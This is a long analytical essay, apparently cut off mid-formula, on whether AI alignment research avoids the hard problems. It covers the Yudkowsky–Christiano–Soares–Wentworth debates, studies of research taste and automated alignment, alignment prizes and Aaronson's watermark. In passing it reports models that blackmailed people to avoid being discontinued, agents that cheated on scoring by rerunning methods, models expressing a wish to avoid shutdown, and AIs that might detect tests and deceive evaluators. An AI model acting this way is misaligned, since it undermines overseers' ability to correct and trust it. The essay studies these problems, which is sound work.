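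Christiano rejected much of the list, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he accepted a good part of this charge. He thought many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards the most tractable work and aren't picky about what it helps with. Scientists in other fields usually do well by choosing problems that look just within reach, but he said this habit might fail in alignment, because people chose the problem for its importance and nobody has made sure that it is soluble.

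### Soares on two research programmes

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares examined about a dozen approaches, mostly through dialogues with imaginary versions of the people behind them, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some. He asked whether each would help with a problem he expects and calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities start working in many new areas at once but its good behaviour fails to carry over.

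One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that truthfulness is desirable, but that the plan doesn't explain how to preserve it through the sharp left turn. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, even though diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truthfulness is much harder to define, since it depends on what the AI's operators understand and which omissions would mislead them. Guaranteeing it would require solving the problem Soares raised.

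The researcher who wrote most of the alignment appendix to the paper on truthful AI largely agreed with Soares, and had warned in the appendix that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties as alignment. The researcher objected, however, to treating the paper as a failed attempt on the hard problem, since it was partly about whether truthfulness would make a good standard for governing AI. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it hardly weakens Soares's complaint that so much of the field was working on something other than the hard problem.

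ELK is a better test, because Christiano's group chose it as a central difficulty. Soares imagined trainers using a reporter to reveal what an AI knows, so they could catch bad intentions early and train them away. His first objection was that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. People get most of their technical knowledge from culture rather than genes, and an AI might likewise learn things in ways its trainers can't easily correct. His second objection was that the AI might invent concepts the reporter can't follow. If the reporter became capable enough to follow them, people would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn, which is the same problem that truthful AI faces.

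Christiano answered that this was too vague to test. He described four ways an AI might gain abilities outside gradient descent: searching internally for plans that work, letting patterns of thought compete, reasoning about how to think better, and adopting new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems, but none looked fatal. For example, he expected an AI that was already aligned to try to stay aligned when it changed how it thought. He asked Soares for a specific description of an AI that would defeat ELK.

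Wentworth objected that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hard part, and that Christiano's method would then miss it. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant only that people should be able to give examples of how a plan fails, not that the problem had to be "formal". He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known weakness in how people exchange keys, while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth basically accepted this.

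Shah's answer was different. He agreed that the plans he considers do little about the sharp left turn, and said this was mostly because he doesn't expect one. Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right. Neither was avoiding a problem he thought likely, so item 38 doesn't explain their choices unless incentives also shaped their beliefs.

Soares counted about three approaches that MIRI supported and one or two others as aimed at the hard problem, and at least nine as assuming it away or trying to get around it. He noted that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, most of the researchers whose work he would count as aimed at the problem, so the tally partly measures agreement with MIRI.

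Soares also differs from Yudkowsky on why the neglect matters. In a companion post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he says it is "flatly false" that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult technically. He is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the parts he considers central. Yudkowsky says in item 38 that the problems are out of reach. Moving researchers onto them could save everyone if Soares is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, the researchers would mostly still fail, though more honestly.

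### Wentworth's postmortem

By December 2024, Wentworth had lost hope that the field would correct itself. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he says that most researchers work on problems where progress is easy rather than on the hard problems that matter. He takes this as given, linking to Soares's post and a series of his own for the arguments, and tries to explain how this happened.

He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AIs argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding, so he stays in alignment research even though Alice understands the hard problem much better.

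Wentworth thinks the same selection happens at AI companies. In his account, a chief executive who wants to build AGI and needs a safety strategy meets two thinkers. One says alignment is incompatible with racing, and the other has a view that permits racing if read loosely. The company adopts the second view, in a version even more favorable to racing.

Selection doesn't explain everything, so Wentworth adds a third newcomer, Carol. She realises that an AI could tamper with its sensors, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She can't see where to start, so she flinches and goes back to something easier. She comes up with reasons for this choice afterwards, and if someone argues her out of one, she finds another.

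One commenter doubted that people avoid hard problems in this way, since the field admires anyone who presents an important new difficulty. People might still avoid hard problems despite that admiration. The ELK report earned its writers respect for describing difficulties, but a newcomer who then spent a year on one of them without a result would find it harder to get another grant.

Wentworth concedes that easy work would crowd out hard work even if the easy work were the right thing to do. His selection argument can therefore explain why a field does tractable research, but can't show that the field is making a mistake.

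A hostile reviewer later argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that most work in most fields is poor anyway. A friendlier reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

Whether tractability is a good guide depends on how likely the hard problem is to exist. Suppose survival requires solving an easy problem, with probability *e*, and that there is a chance *q* that no hard problem exists. If one does exist, researchers solve it with probability *h*. The chance of survival is then

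*e* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *h*)

Suppose *e* is 80% and *h* is 1%. If the hard problem certainly exists, raising *e* to 90% adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, while raising *h* to 2% adds 0.8. If there is a 30% chance that the hard problem doesn't exist, raising *e* adds about 3.1 points and raising *h* adds about 0.6. Soares and Shah could therefore agree on every fact about the field and still recommend different kinds of work, because they disagree about *q*.

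### What counts as a hard problem

Critics of the field also mean different things by "hard". In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic defines the hard problem as the one that remains when models are so capable that people often can't understand what the models are doing. Researchers now fix bad behaviour by reading what a model did. Leike compares fixing it in those more capable models to improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

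Christiano's method suggests defining a hard problem more broadly, as anything that blocks the best current methods. This includes the difficulties in the ELK report, but also ordinary failures, such as a user persuading a model to act against its safety training.

Under a third definition, a problem is hard if nobody has made much progress on it. Soares's diamond example and the blank wall that Carol meets both fit this definition. The field can never do well by this standard, because a problem stops counting as hard once people start to solve it.

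Critics of the field can disagree widely about which research avoids the hard problems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) agrees that the field is off track and that nobody knows how to supervise superhuman AI, but it calls this a solvable machine learning problem that researchers can study on real models as they improve. A critic with that view would worry more about theory unconnected to real models than about experiments on current ones.

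### How the effort is divided

The most detailed figures cover papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model read the titles and abstracts of every paper accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 and classed 2,328 as AI safety. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, 584 about attacking models or defending them, and 457 about training models to behave well. Another 164 were about scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their goals that MIRI long favoured.

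Sorting these topics by the three definitions gives very different results:

| Meaning of "hard problem" | Topics that count as working on it | Share of papers that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| What blocks current methods | Training, attacks and robustness, safeguards, scalable oversight | 40% |
| What remains when AI outstrips its overseers | Scalable oversight, deception, control, deliberately misaligned test models, agent foundations | 90%, or 62% if interpretability counts |
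| What nobody has made much progress on | Agent foundations | 99% |

The sorting is rough, and a paper on the right topic can still study a trivial version of it. The result depends most on how interpretability is classified. Soares endorses interpretability research, but thinks it would solve his problem only if it succeeded far beyond the field's current aims. Counting only conference papers also misses much of what alignment researchers publish on forums and company websites.

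Staff figures show a similar pattern. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, including 122 in interpretability groups, 100 in groups that evaluate models, and 8 in agent foundations. But it assigns each organisation a single topic, so it counts all 40 of its Anthropic researchers under interpretability. Large companies work on more topics than this suggests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists separate Google DeepMind teams for several topics, including overseeing advanced AI, interpretability, automated alignment research and controlling misaligned models. The staff numbers are also guesses based on websites and LinkedIn pages, and one commenter suspected that the true total was 50 to 100% higher.

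Agent foundations has shrunk partly because MIRI stopped doing it. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of research directions, lists only one agent foundations event in 2024, the year MIRI changed course. According to estimates of its staffing, MIRI closed its technical team of about ten people that year and began advocacy work, a decision that rewards for easy papers can't explain.

Item 38 may better describe researchers new to the field. The conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 999 in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet met. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available, 150 had a clear link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the field's own institutions, who probably face the usual academic pressure to publish.

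Some people are trying to correct the imbalance. Reed (2026) interviewed a researcher whose new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected approaches. The researcher thinks that the leading companies' broadly similar plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### What tractable work can do

Shah now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that people can already see many of the underlying problems, such as the difficulty of overseeing AI and the need to look inside it. Researchers can therefore improve their methods before the stakes become extreme, but the methods would still have to work on an AI strong enough to take over. Shah also put little weight on the good behaviour of current models, because the problems that first worried him, such as AIs whose reasoning people can't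 follow, had not yet appeared.

Wiblin also writes in his summary of the interview that Shah's team now has enough ideas but too few people to carry them out. A change meant to make Gemini, Google's main AI model, safer can interfere with any of perhaps a hundred other requirements. Shah wants people who will get the obvious improvement into the model more than people who will write a clever paper about the ideal one. Publishing may therefore matter less inside companies than item 38 suggests. But rewarding researchers for whatever gets into the next model could make them focus even more on the problems of current models.

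Leike's team did work on a hard problem. It spent a good part of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and Leike reports that it made little progress. Simple methods worked much better on visible misbehaviour. Most earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued, and some extra training data almost eliminated this kind of behaviour.

Leike thinks this easier work can help solve the hard problem indirectly. In his view, researchers only need to align an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the remaining work of aligning a superintelligence. They can check this AI's work because it is in their own field.

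A year earlier, Wentworth had included almost exactly this hope among Carol's excuses. The hope could still be right, since people can flinch from a problem and still give a good reason. A commenter on Leike's post made the more substantial objection that human science corrects itself because different researchers make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake and approve one another's work.

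Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, supports automating alignment research but doesn't want to leave the hard parts to AI. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that an AI that does this research may itself be hard to align, and that a race between companies might leave it too little time to do the work. People who have never worked on the hard parts also won't know what to ask of the AI or how to judge its results.

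Hubinger thought current models were mostly well aligned, but that researchers had met only easy versions of the problem. Models that misbehaved tended to write down their bad reasoning, so people could see whether a fix had worked. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20 to 25% chance of catastrophe from training AIs to pursue long-term results in the world, as an AI chief executive would. Such training rewards gathering money and influence, and can give an AI the long-term goals that make deception worthwhile. This was the largest of the three risks he had estimated, and in late 2025 it was also the least tested, because developers had done little training of that kind.

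Hubinger wants to study this danger early with "model organisms", AIs that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares them to fruit flies, which biologists use because they are easy to study. Since the researchers know what they put into the model, they can tell whether a method finds or removes it. They can then try the method on models whose goals nobody knows.

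Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of work in item 13. He wrote that producing later problems early helps to the extent that researchers foresee them, reproduce them, and find laboratory solutions that still work on the real thing. He doubted that anyone could do all of this for every dangerous problem.

His conditions are a better test for streetlighting than how easy the work is. It may be quite easy to train a model to run a simulated business for months and check whether it starts to hoard resources, and this could reproduce a danger that Hubinger expects later. A filter that blocks more rude answers doesn't reproduce such a danger, even if a large team spends two years building it.

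## Whether anyone can tell good alignment research from bad

Bad incentives would do less damage if funders could recognise real progress. Yudkowsky says in item 38 of the 2022 list that the field cannot recognise it, and he expects a billion dollars in funding to produce mostly noise.

More money could even make things worse. Suppose a field writes 100 papers a year, five of them good, and each researcher has time to read 100. New funding then brings in less able researchers, and the field writes 1,000 papers, 20 of them good. There are now four times as many good papers, but a researcher who can't tell good from bad and reads 100 at random will find about two of them instead of five. A researcher who can tell them apart will find all 20. If the newcomers had been as able as everyone else, the researcher reading at random would still have found about five, so the extra money would have neither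 helped nor hurt that reader.

Telling good research from bad involves several tasks, some much harder than others. A field could be good at checking results, mediocre at ranking proposals and hopeless at judging whether results will hold for far more capable AIs. If a paper reports that a new kind of training makes a small model lie less, other researchers can check the result by repeating the training and counting the lies. Before the work is done, a funder has to rank the idea against other proposals, such as a plan to study what happens inside a model when it lies. Anyone who hopes to rely on the training later has to know whether it will still work on a far more capable AI, which might recognise the test and lie only when it isn't being tested.

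### Checking and producing

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about people's ability to check alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development, and he expected that people could check alignment research done by AIs. If he is right, people can recognise a solution they could not have produced themselves.

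In items 28 to 30, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI will consider options people don't, that its plans will take effect in a world nobody fully understands, and that any plan people could check completely would be too weak to save them. In item 36 he gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the whole design and still not see why cold air comes out, because it relies on physics they don't know. His doubts in item 40 about outside geniuses and their funders are a separate matter, because they concern work by human researchers.

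People might be unable to check an AI's design for a molecular factory but able to check a short paper on why a training method fails. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example also supports Christiano's view more than Yudkowsky intended, because the medieval observer could switch the machine on and feel the cold air without understanding how it works. Engineers check many things by testing them, which works unless the test could be fatal or the important effects stay hidden.

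Mathematics fits Christiano's view almost perfectly. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a newly announced proof, made with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written for the proof-checking program Lean. Lean checks every step against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust the author. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they wanted, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

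Anyone can confirm an attack on a security design by carrying it out. When Adleman broke one of the ciphers that Rivest and Shamir had suggested, they could check the attack themselves. But nobody can confirm that a design is secure by running a test, since that is a claim about every possible attack, including those nobody has imagined. Security professionals mostly rely on time instead. A cipher is probably sound if capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. When one turns out to be unsound, its users lose money or secrets and switch to another.

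Alignment proposals resemble security designs. In the ELK report's builder and breaker game, the breaker may describe an AI that would pass the proposed training and still deceive people. Other researchers can follow the example even if they would never have thought of it, which supports Christiano's view. But they have no comparable way to confirm that an unbroken proposal is safe. Time also helps less than it does in security, because nobody can yet test the proposal on the kind of AI it is meant for, and Yudkowsky thinks that if it failed, nobody would survive to try another.

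Christiano concedes part of this when he writes that researchers don't get clear evidence from reality about "which analogies are the right ones". A researcher can therefore verify the solution to a small problem without knowing how closely that problem resembles the large one.

Finding a flaw doesn't settle how promising a line of research is. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often objects to one way of carrying out an idea, such as using interpretability tools in training, when future researchers will be free to choose a better way. To dismiss the whole idea, a critic would have to show that every version fails, which is much harder for others to check than a single flaw.

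### How well people and AI models rank proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) provides the best evidence about ranking. It compared the judgements of AI models with those of experienced safety researchers. The team started with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which questions might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions, including some that the team wrote.

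Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals. A score of 1 meant a proposal was like the output of a typical language model, and a 5, the work of a full-time safety researcher. Four people scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, on which they put agreement between researchers at 77%.

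That figure is an estimate because, for many pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead took a score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where they could use another researcher who had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this is only just better than chance. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model's score from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

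Some of Fable 5's errors arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, though the instructions told judges not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Showing models some of the researchers' earlier preferences helped less consistently, and often led the models to look for techniques that particular researchers liked.

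A commenter on *TASTE* suspected that both the people and the models could have done better, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Effort does seem to matter for Fable 5, which scored only 48% on its lowest setting. The researchers might also have agreed more if they had spent a day on each proposal.

### What 77% agreement means

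More time would have removed some of the disagreement but probably not most of it. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts such as how widely a technique would work or how future AIs would behave, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

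It is tempting to read 77% as the researchers' accuracy, but it only measures how often they agree. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

This comes to 77% if *a* is about 87%, which would make the researchers very good judges, or if *a* is about 13%, which would make them terrible ones, so we can't tell from agreement alone which they are. If researchers learned their taste from the same people, their mistakes also won't be independent, and they could agree more often without being more accurate.

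The ten researchers came from MATS and from Constellation, a safety research centre, and the proposals were all for experiments of the sort that Anthropic's fellows do. Yudkowsky could reasonably argue that people who trained in one field will tend to agree about which of its proposals are good, whether or not any of them would help with a superintelligence. Nobody carried out the proposals as part of the study, so it doesn't show which one in each pair would have led to better research.

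The study is evidence against the literal claim that the field has no recognition function, at least if that means it has no shared standards. When a safety researcher feels sure, after discussion, that one proposal is much better than another, other researchers usually agree. For typical proposals and first impressions, the 53% figure is much closer to what Yudkowsky describes.

Low agreement also occurs outside alignment. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three expert annotators compared pairs of research proposals and could call either one better or the two equal. They were unanimous only 5 to 12% of the time, depending on the criterion. Random answers would be unanimous 11% of the time. Many of the proposals may have been about equally good, but the result suggests that experts in other fields also find proposals hard to rank. Low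 agreement often does less harm in those fields, because experiments later show who was right.

### Failures that come with a score

AI does much better at safety research when a test decides what counts as success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also August 2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to two days on each failure. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score.

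The score depended on three to five tests for each failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that left any test unimproved scored zero overall. They also kept one test hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

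For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these failures each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test their ideas and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it.

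The uneven contest does show how much a tight feedback loop can help. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction. Being good at picking ideas may matter much less when anyone can try 150 of them and see how each one scores.

*TasteVal* (2026) makes the contest fairer by letting the people run experiments and learn from them. Its human baseline comes from 24 researchers with directly relevant experience. They all had the same limits on computing and time and used the same AI programmer, and each was also paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading beforehand. At least two people attempted each task and only the best attempt counts, so the baseline is higher than an average researcher's result.

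A score can mislead even when everyone can check it. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier result, though none of these became a reported method. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but this check could detect only large losses. All ten reported methods passed it, even though they made the models worse at following precise instructions, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

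### Whether success carries over to stronger AI

Yudkowsky thinks a score on today's models is useful only if it predicts what will happen with an AI able to overpower humanity. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants safety researchers to create many more numerically scored tasks so that AI can work on them. But frmsaul accepts that people still have to decide what is worth measuring, and that it is harder to put a number on whether a technique will keep working as models get smarter.

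Chen and colleagues did test whether a weaker model could help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

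Christiano thinks developers may only need to take small steps. Yudkowsky worries about a drastic change from safe systems to dangerous ones. Christiano replied that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a jump, because developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable. A method would only have to work on the next, slightly stronger AI, and people could then check it again.

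This makes the problem easier, as long as people notice when a method stops working. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing a serious failure that nobody notices, the chance of getting through ten steps without one is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of missing a failure may also grow with each step, since a more capable AI is better at recognising a test and giving the answers its makers want. It would then score as well as an AI that the method had fixed. Chen and colleagues also note that some failures are too rare or too minor in weak models for anyone to have written a test for them, so their agents would have nothing to work on.

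### The contrast with mathematics

AI does far better at mathematics than at ranking safety proposals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, and has already helped to solve problems that had been open for years. Baig and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that scored near chance on TASTE.

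Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of math problems and reward only correct answers. Nobody has a large collection of safety proposals labelled with how much they eventually helped. Developers could use AI graders instead, but that risks training models to produce work that only looks good. Mowshowitz already sees signs of this in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants, and seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

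Another difference is that mathematics tests measure whether answers are correct, while TASTE measures whether a model agrees with a few researchers. A model that scores badly on TASTE may have worse judgement than they do, or it may have noticed something they missed, and the study can't show which.

Mathematicians need taste too, since the proof checker Lean can't determine which theorems are worth proving. But a mathematician with poor taste proves true results that nobody needs, whereas an alignment researcher with poor taste might persuade people to trust a method that fails when it matters. Turning alignment into mathematics would only partly help, because Lean could check a proof that a certain kind of AI never resists being switched off, but not whether the AI in a company's data centre is of that kind.

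Researchers could supply some of the missing feedback. They could rank a set of proposals, carry out a random selection of them, and see which of the resulting methods still work on the models available three years later. This would test whether researchers who agree are also right, at least about moderately stronger AI. Yudkowsky could rank the same proposals, since he implies in item 40 that he can tell good work from bad when funders can't. Christiano suggested something similar in 2022. He argued that if two decades of evidence support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict better than people who don't share them. Christiano offered to make his own predictions on any questions Yudkowsky thought would show this.

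## Whether money and talent from other fields can buy progress

Funders who can't tell good alignment research from bad might still hope to buy progress by hiring people who have been brilliant at something else. Yudkowsky expects this to fail too. In item 40 of the 2022 list he considers paying $5 million each to "legible" geniuses, meaning people from fields where anyone can quickly see whose results are good. He gives three reasons for expecting little from them:

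- They might not do equally great work where feedback is slow.
- They chose a field in which their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
- The ability that core alignment work requires is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it.

The point about feedback concerns working conditions as much as people, and a funder can change some of those conditions. The point about choosing a field is a reason to expect geniuses to pick the wrong problems, but not a reason to expect them to do badly on a problem somebody else picked.

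Even if the ability is rare, the money may not be wasted. Suppose that one genius in 50 has it. A billion dollars would hire 200 geniuses at $5 million each, and four of them would be able to do the work. The other 196 might well produce the noise that Yudkowsky predicts in item 38. But he thinks humanity has only one such person, so four more would be well worth $250 million each, provided that somebody could identify them.

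Yudkowsky concedes that talented people are a better bet if they are young, interested and well read. This explains how he can say in item 43 that half the people going into string theory should have gone into alignment instead. String theory attracts plenty of legible geniuses, but people entering a field are mostly young. String theorists also have few experiments to test their ideas against, so they may be used to slow feedback.

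### Who has to judge, and when

Every way of paying for research relies on somebody's judgement, but of different things and at different times.

| Payment | What the funder has to judge | When |
|---|---|---|
| Salary for a star | The person | Before they have done any alignment work |
| Grant | A proposal and the people behind it | Before the work |
| Contest | A finished entry | Weeks or months after the work |
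| Reward after the fact | How much a result really helped | Possibly years later |

Yudkowsky prefers rewards after the fact, combined with advances to promising people. The advances matter because hard problems make the promised reward a poor bet. Suppose that a year's work costs a researcher *c*, succeeds with probability *s*, and earns a reward *V* if the judge recognises the success, which happens with probability *r*. The work pays on average only if

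*s* × *r* × *V* > *c*

If *c* is $100,000, *s* is 2% and *r* is 50%, the reward has to exceed $10 million. Even then, most people can't afford to work for a year with only a 1% chance of being paid.

Late rewards also attract fake work. If worthless but impressive work costs as much as honest work and fools the judge with probability *f*, it pays better whenever *f* is greater than *s* × *r*, which is 1% here. Waiting should make the judge harder to fool. A funder could even promise to pay once humanity has survived its first superintelligence. By then people should know much more about which methods worked, but they would still have to divide the credit.

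### Contests

ARC ran a contest on ELK in early 2022, a few months before Yudkowsky published his list. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed training method. ARC thought many people could contribute, because it had explored only a small fraction of the possible methods. It judged entries by looking for a counterexample to each one, as the breaker does in the ELK report, so it didn't have to guess how promising it was.

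ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody solved ELK, and no prize came near the $50,000 maximum. ARC later made a different open problem central to its approach, namely how to reason while treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

The participants were modest about their results. One person spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if the person had been eligible. They didn't consider the proposals substantial progress on alignment, but had learned enough to find fault with the ELK report. Another entrant, in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, described spending a lot of time on apparent dead ends and learning some basic machine learning along the way.

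The contest did provide the quick feedback that legible geniuses are used to. One losing entrant had suggested training many reporters and picking out the unusual ones, since honest reporters should be rarer than dishonest ones. Someone replied that there are a great many variants of the dishonest reporter, each more likely to turn up than the honest one, so being unusual is not evidence of honesty. Within a few comments, the entrant agreed that the idea would not work.

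The prize may have done more to attract people than to produce ideas. Sam Marks, one of the first-round winners, was then a graduate student in mathematics and later worked on alignment at Anthropic. He fits Yudkowsky's concession about young and interested talent, but he might have moved into alignment without the prize.

AI Alignment Awards, a contest on goal misgeneralization and corrigibility, announced its winners in 2023. It received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000. The final judges were Soares, Wentworth and Ngo. Soares and Wentworth share much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about the field, so their praise is better evidence against him than praise from an optimist.

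Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won the largest prize for work on the AI with a shutdown button. He proved that, under certain conditions, a more useful AI will more often try to cause or prevent the pressing of its button. He proposes dropping the condition that the AI can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician usually stays torn if the law firm offers another $100. Thornley wants an AI to be torn in this way between being shut down sooner and later, so that it won't give anything up to change the timing. Soares wanted a shorter and deeper treatment but called Thornley's work "a great start".

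Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two reasonable requirements for such an AI conflict. One is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the higher average score. The other is that if an action scores better both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should prefer that action, whatever it does to the chance of shutdown. Four actions are enough to show the conflict:

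| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The rule about averages makes the AI prefer A to B and C to D. The other rule makes it prefer B to C and D to A, so its preferences are circular. Soares expected the result to be useful because anyone can now ask which of the two requirements a proposed solution fails to meet.

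Anybody can check a proof like this, so a contest can reward it without relying much on the judges' taste, but the other entries took more taste to judge. Wentworth thought one $11,000 winner's proposal was not particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Jan Betley, whose team later came across emergent misalignment, got only an honourable mention, for an entry on corrigibility.

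The contest also paid for work that would have existed anyway. One $6,000 prize went to a paper from researchers already at Anthropic, who had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. They found that training on human ratings can make a model express a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

Small prizes don't keep attracting people, and they probably don't attract famous ones. An earlier AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds, according to its LessWrong page. The page lists the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to organise as obstacles. Larger prizes might not help. One critic of later contests warned that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look fishy to established machine learning researchers.

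### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing theory, is close to the kind of genius Yudkowsky had in mind. In June 2022, about two weeks after the list appeared, he announced that he was taking a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and he ended up staying for two years.

Money did not persuade Aaronson to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!* (2022), he explained that some of his blog's readers had asked what it would take. He told them he would need a technical question that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on, since he had a terrible record with work he did only because he felt he should. Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious.

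Aaronson's history supports Yudkowsky's point about how geniuses choose their fields. He had known about the warnings since about 2005, and he admitted keeping his distance until impressive AI systems made the subject respectable. He defended this by saying he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. In 2024, in *Openness on OpenAI*, he called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject "a huge mistake".

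He arrived with large questions, including how an AI can learn safely when a single wrong move might kill someone, and how a weak agent can check a stronger one. His best-known result, a hidden watermark for text written by AI, addressed a narrower problem. He discussed it in an interview with Filan (2023).

A language model gives each possible next word *i* a probability *pᵢ* and then picks one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random choice. It uses a secret key and the preceding words to compute a random-looking number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each word, and picks the word with the largest value of

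*rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*)

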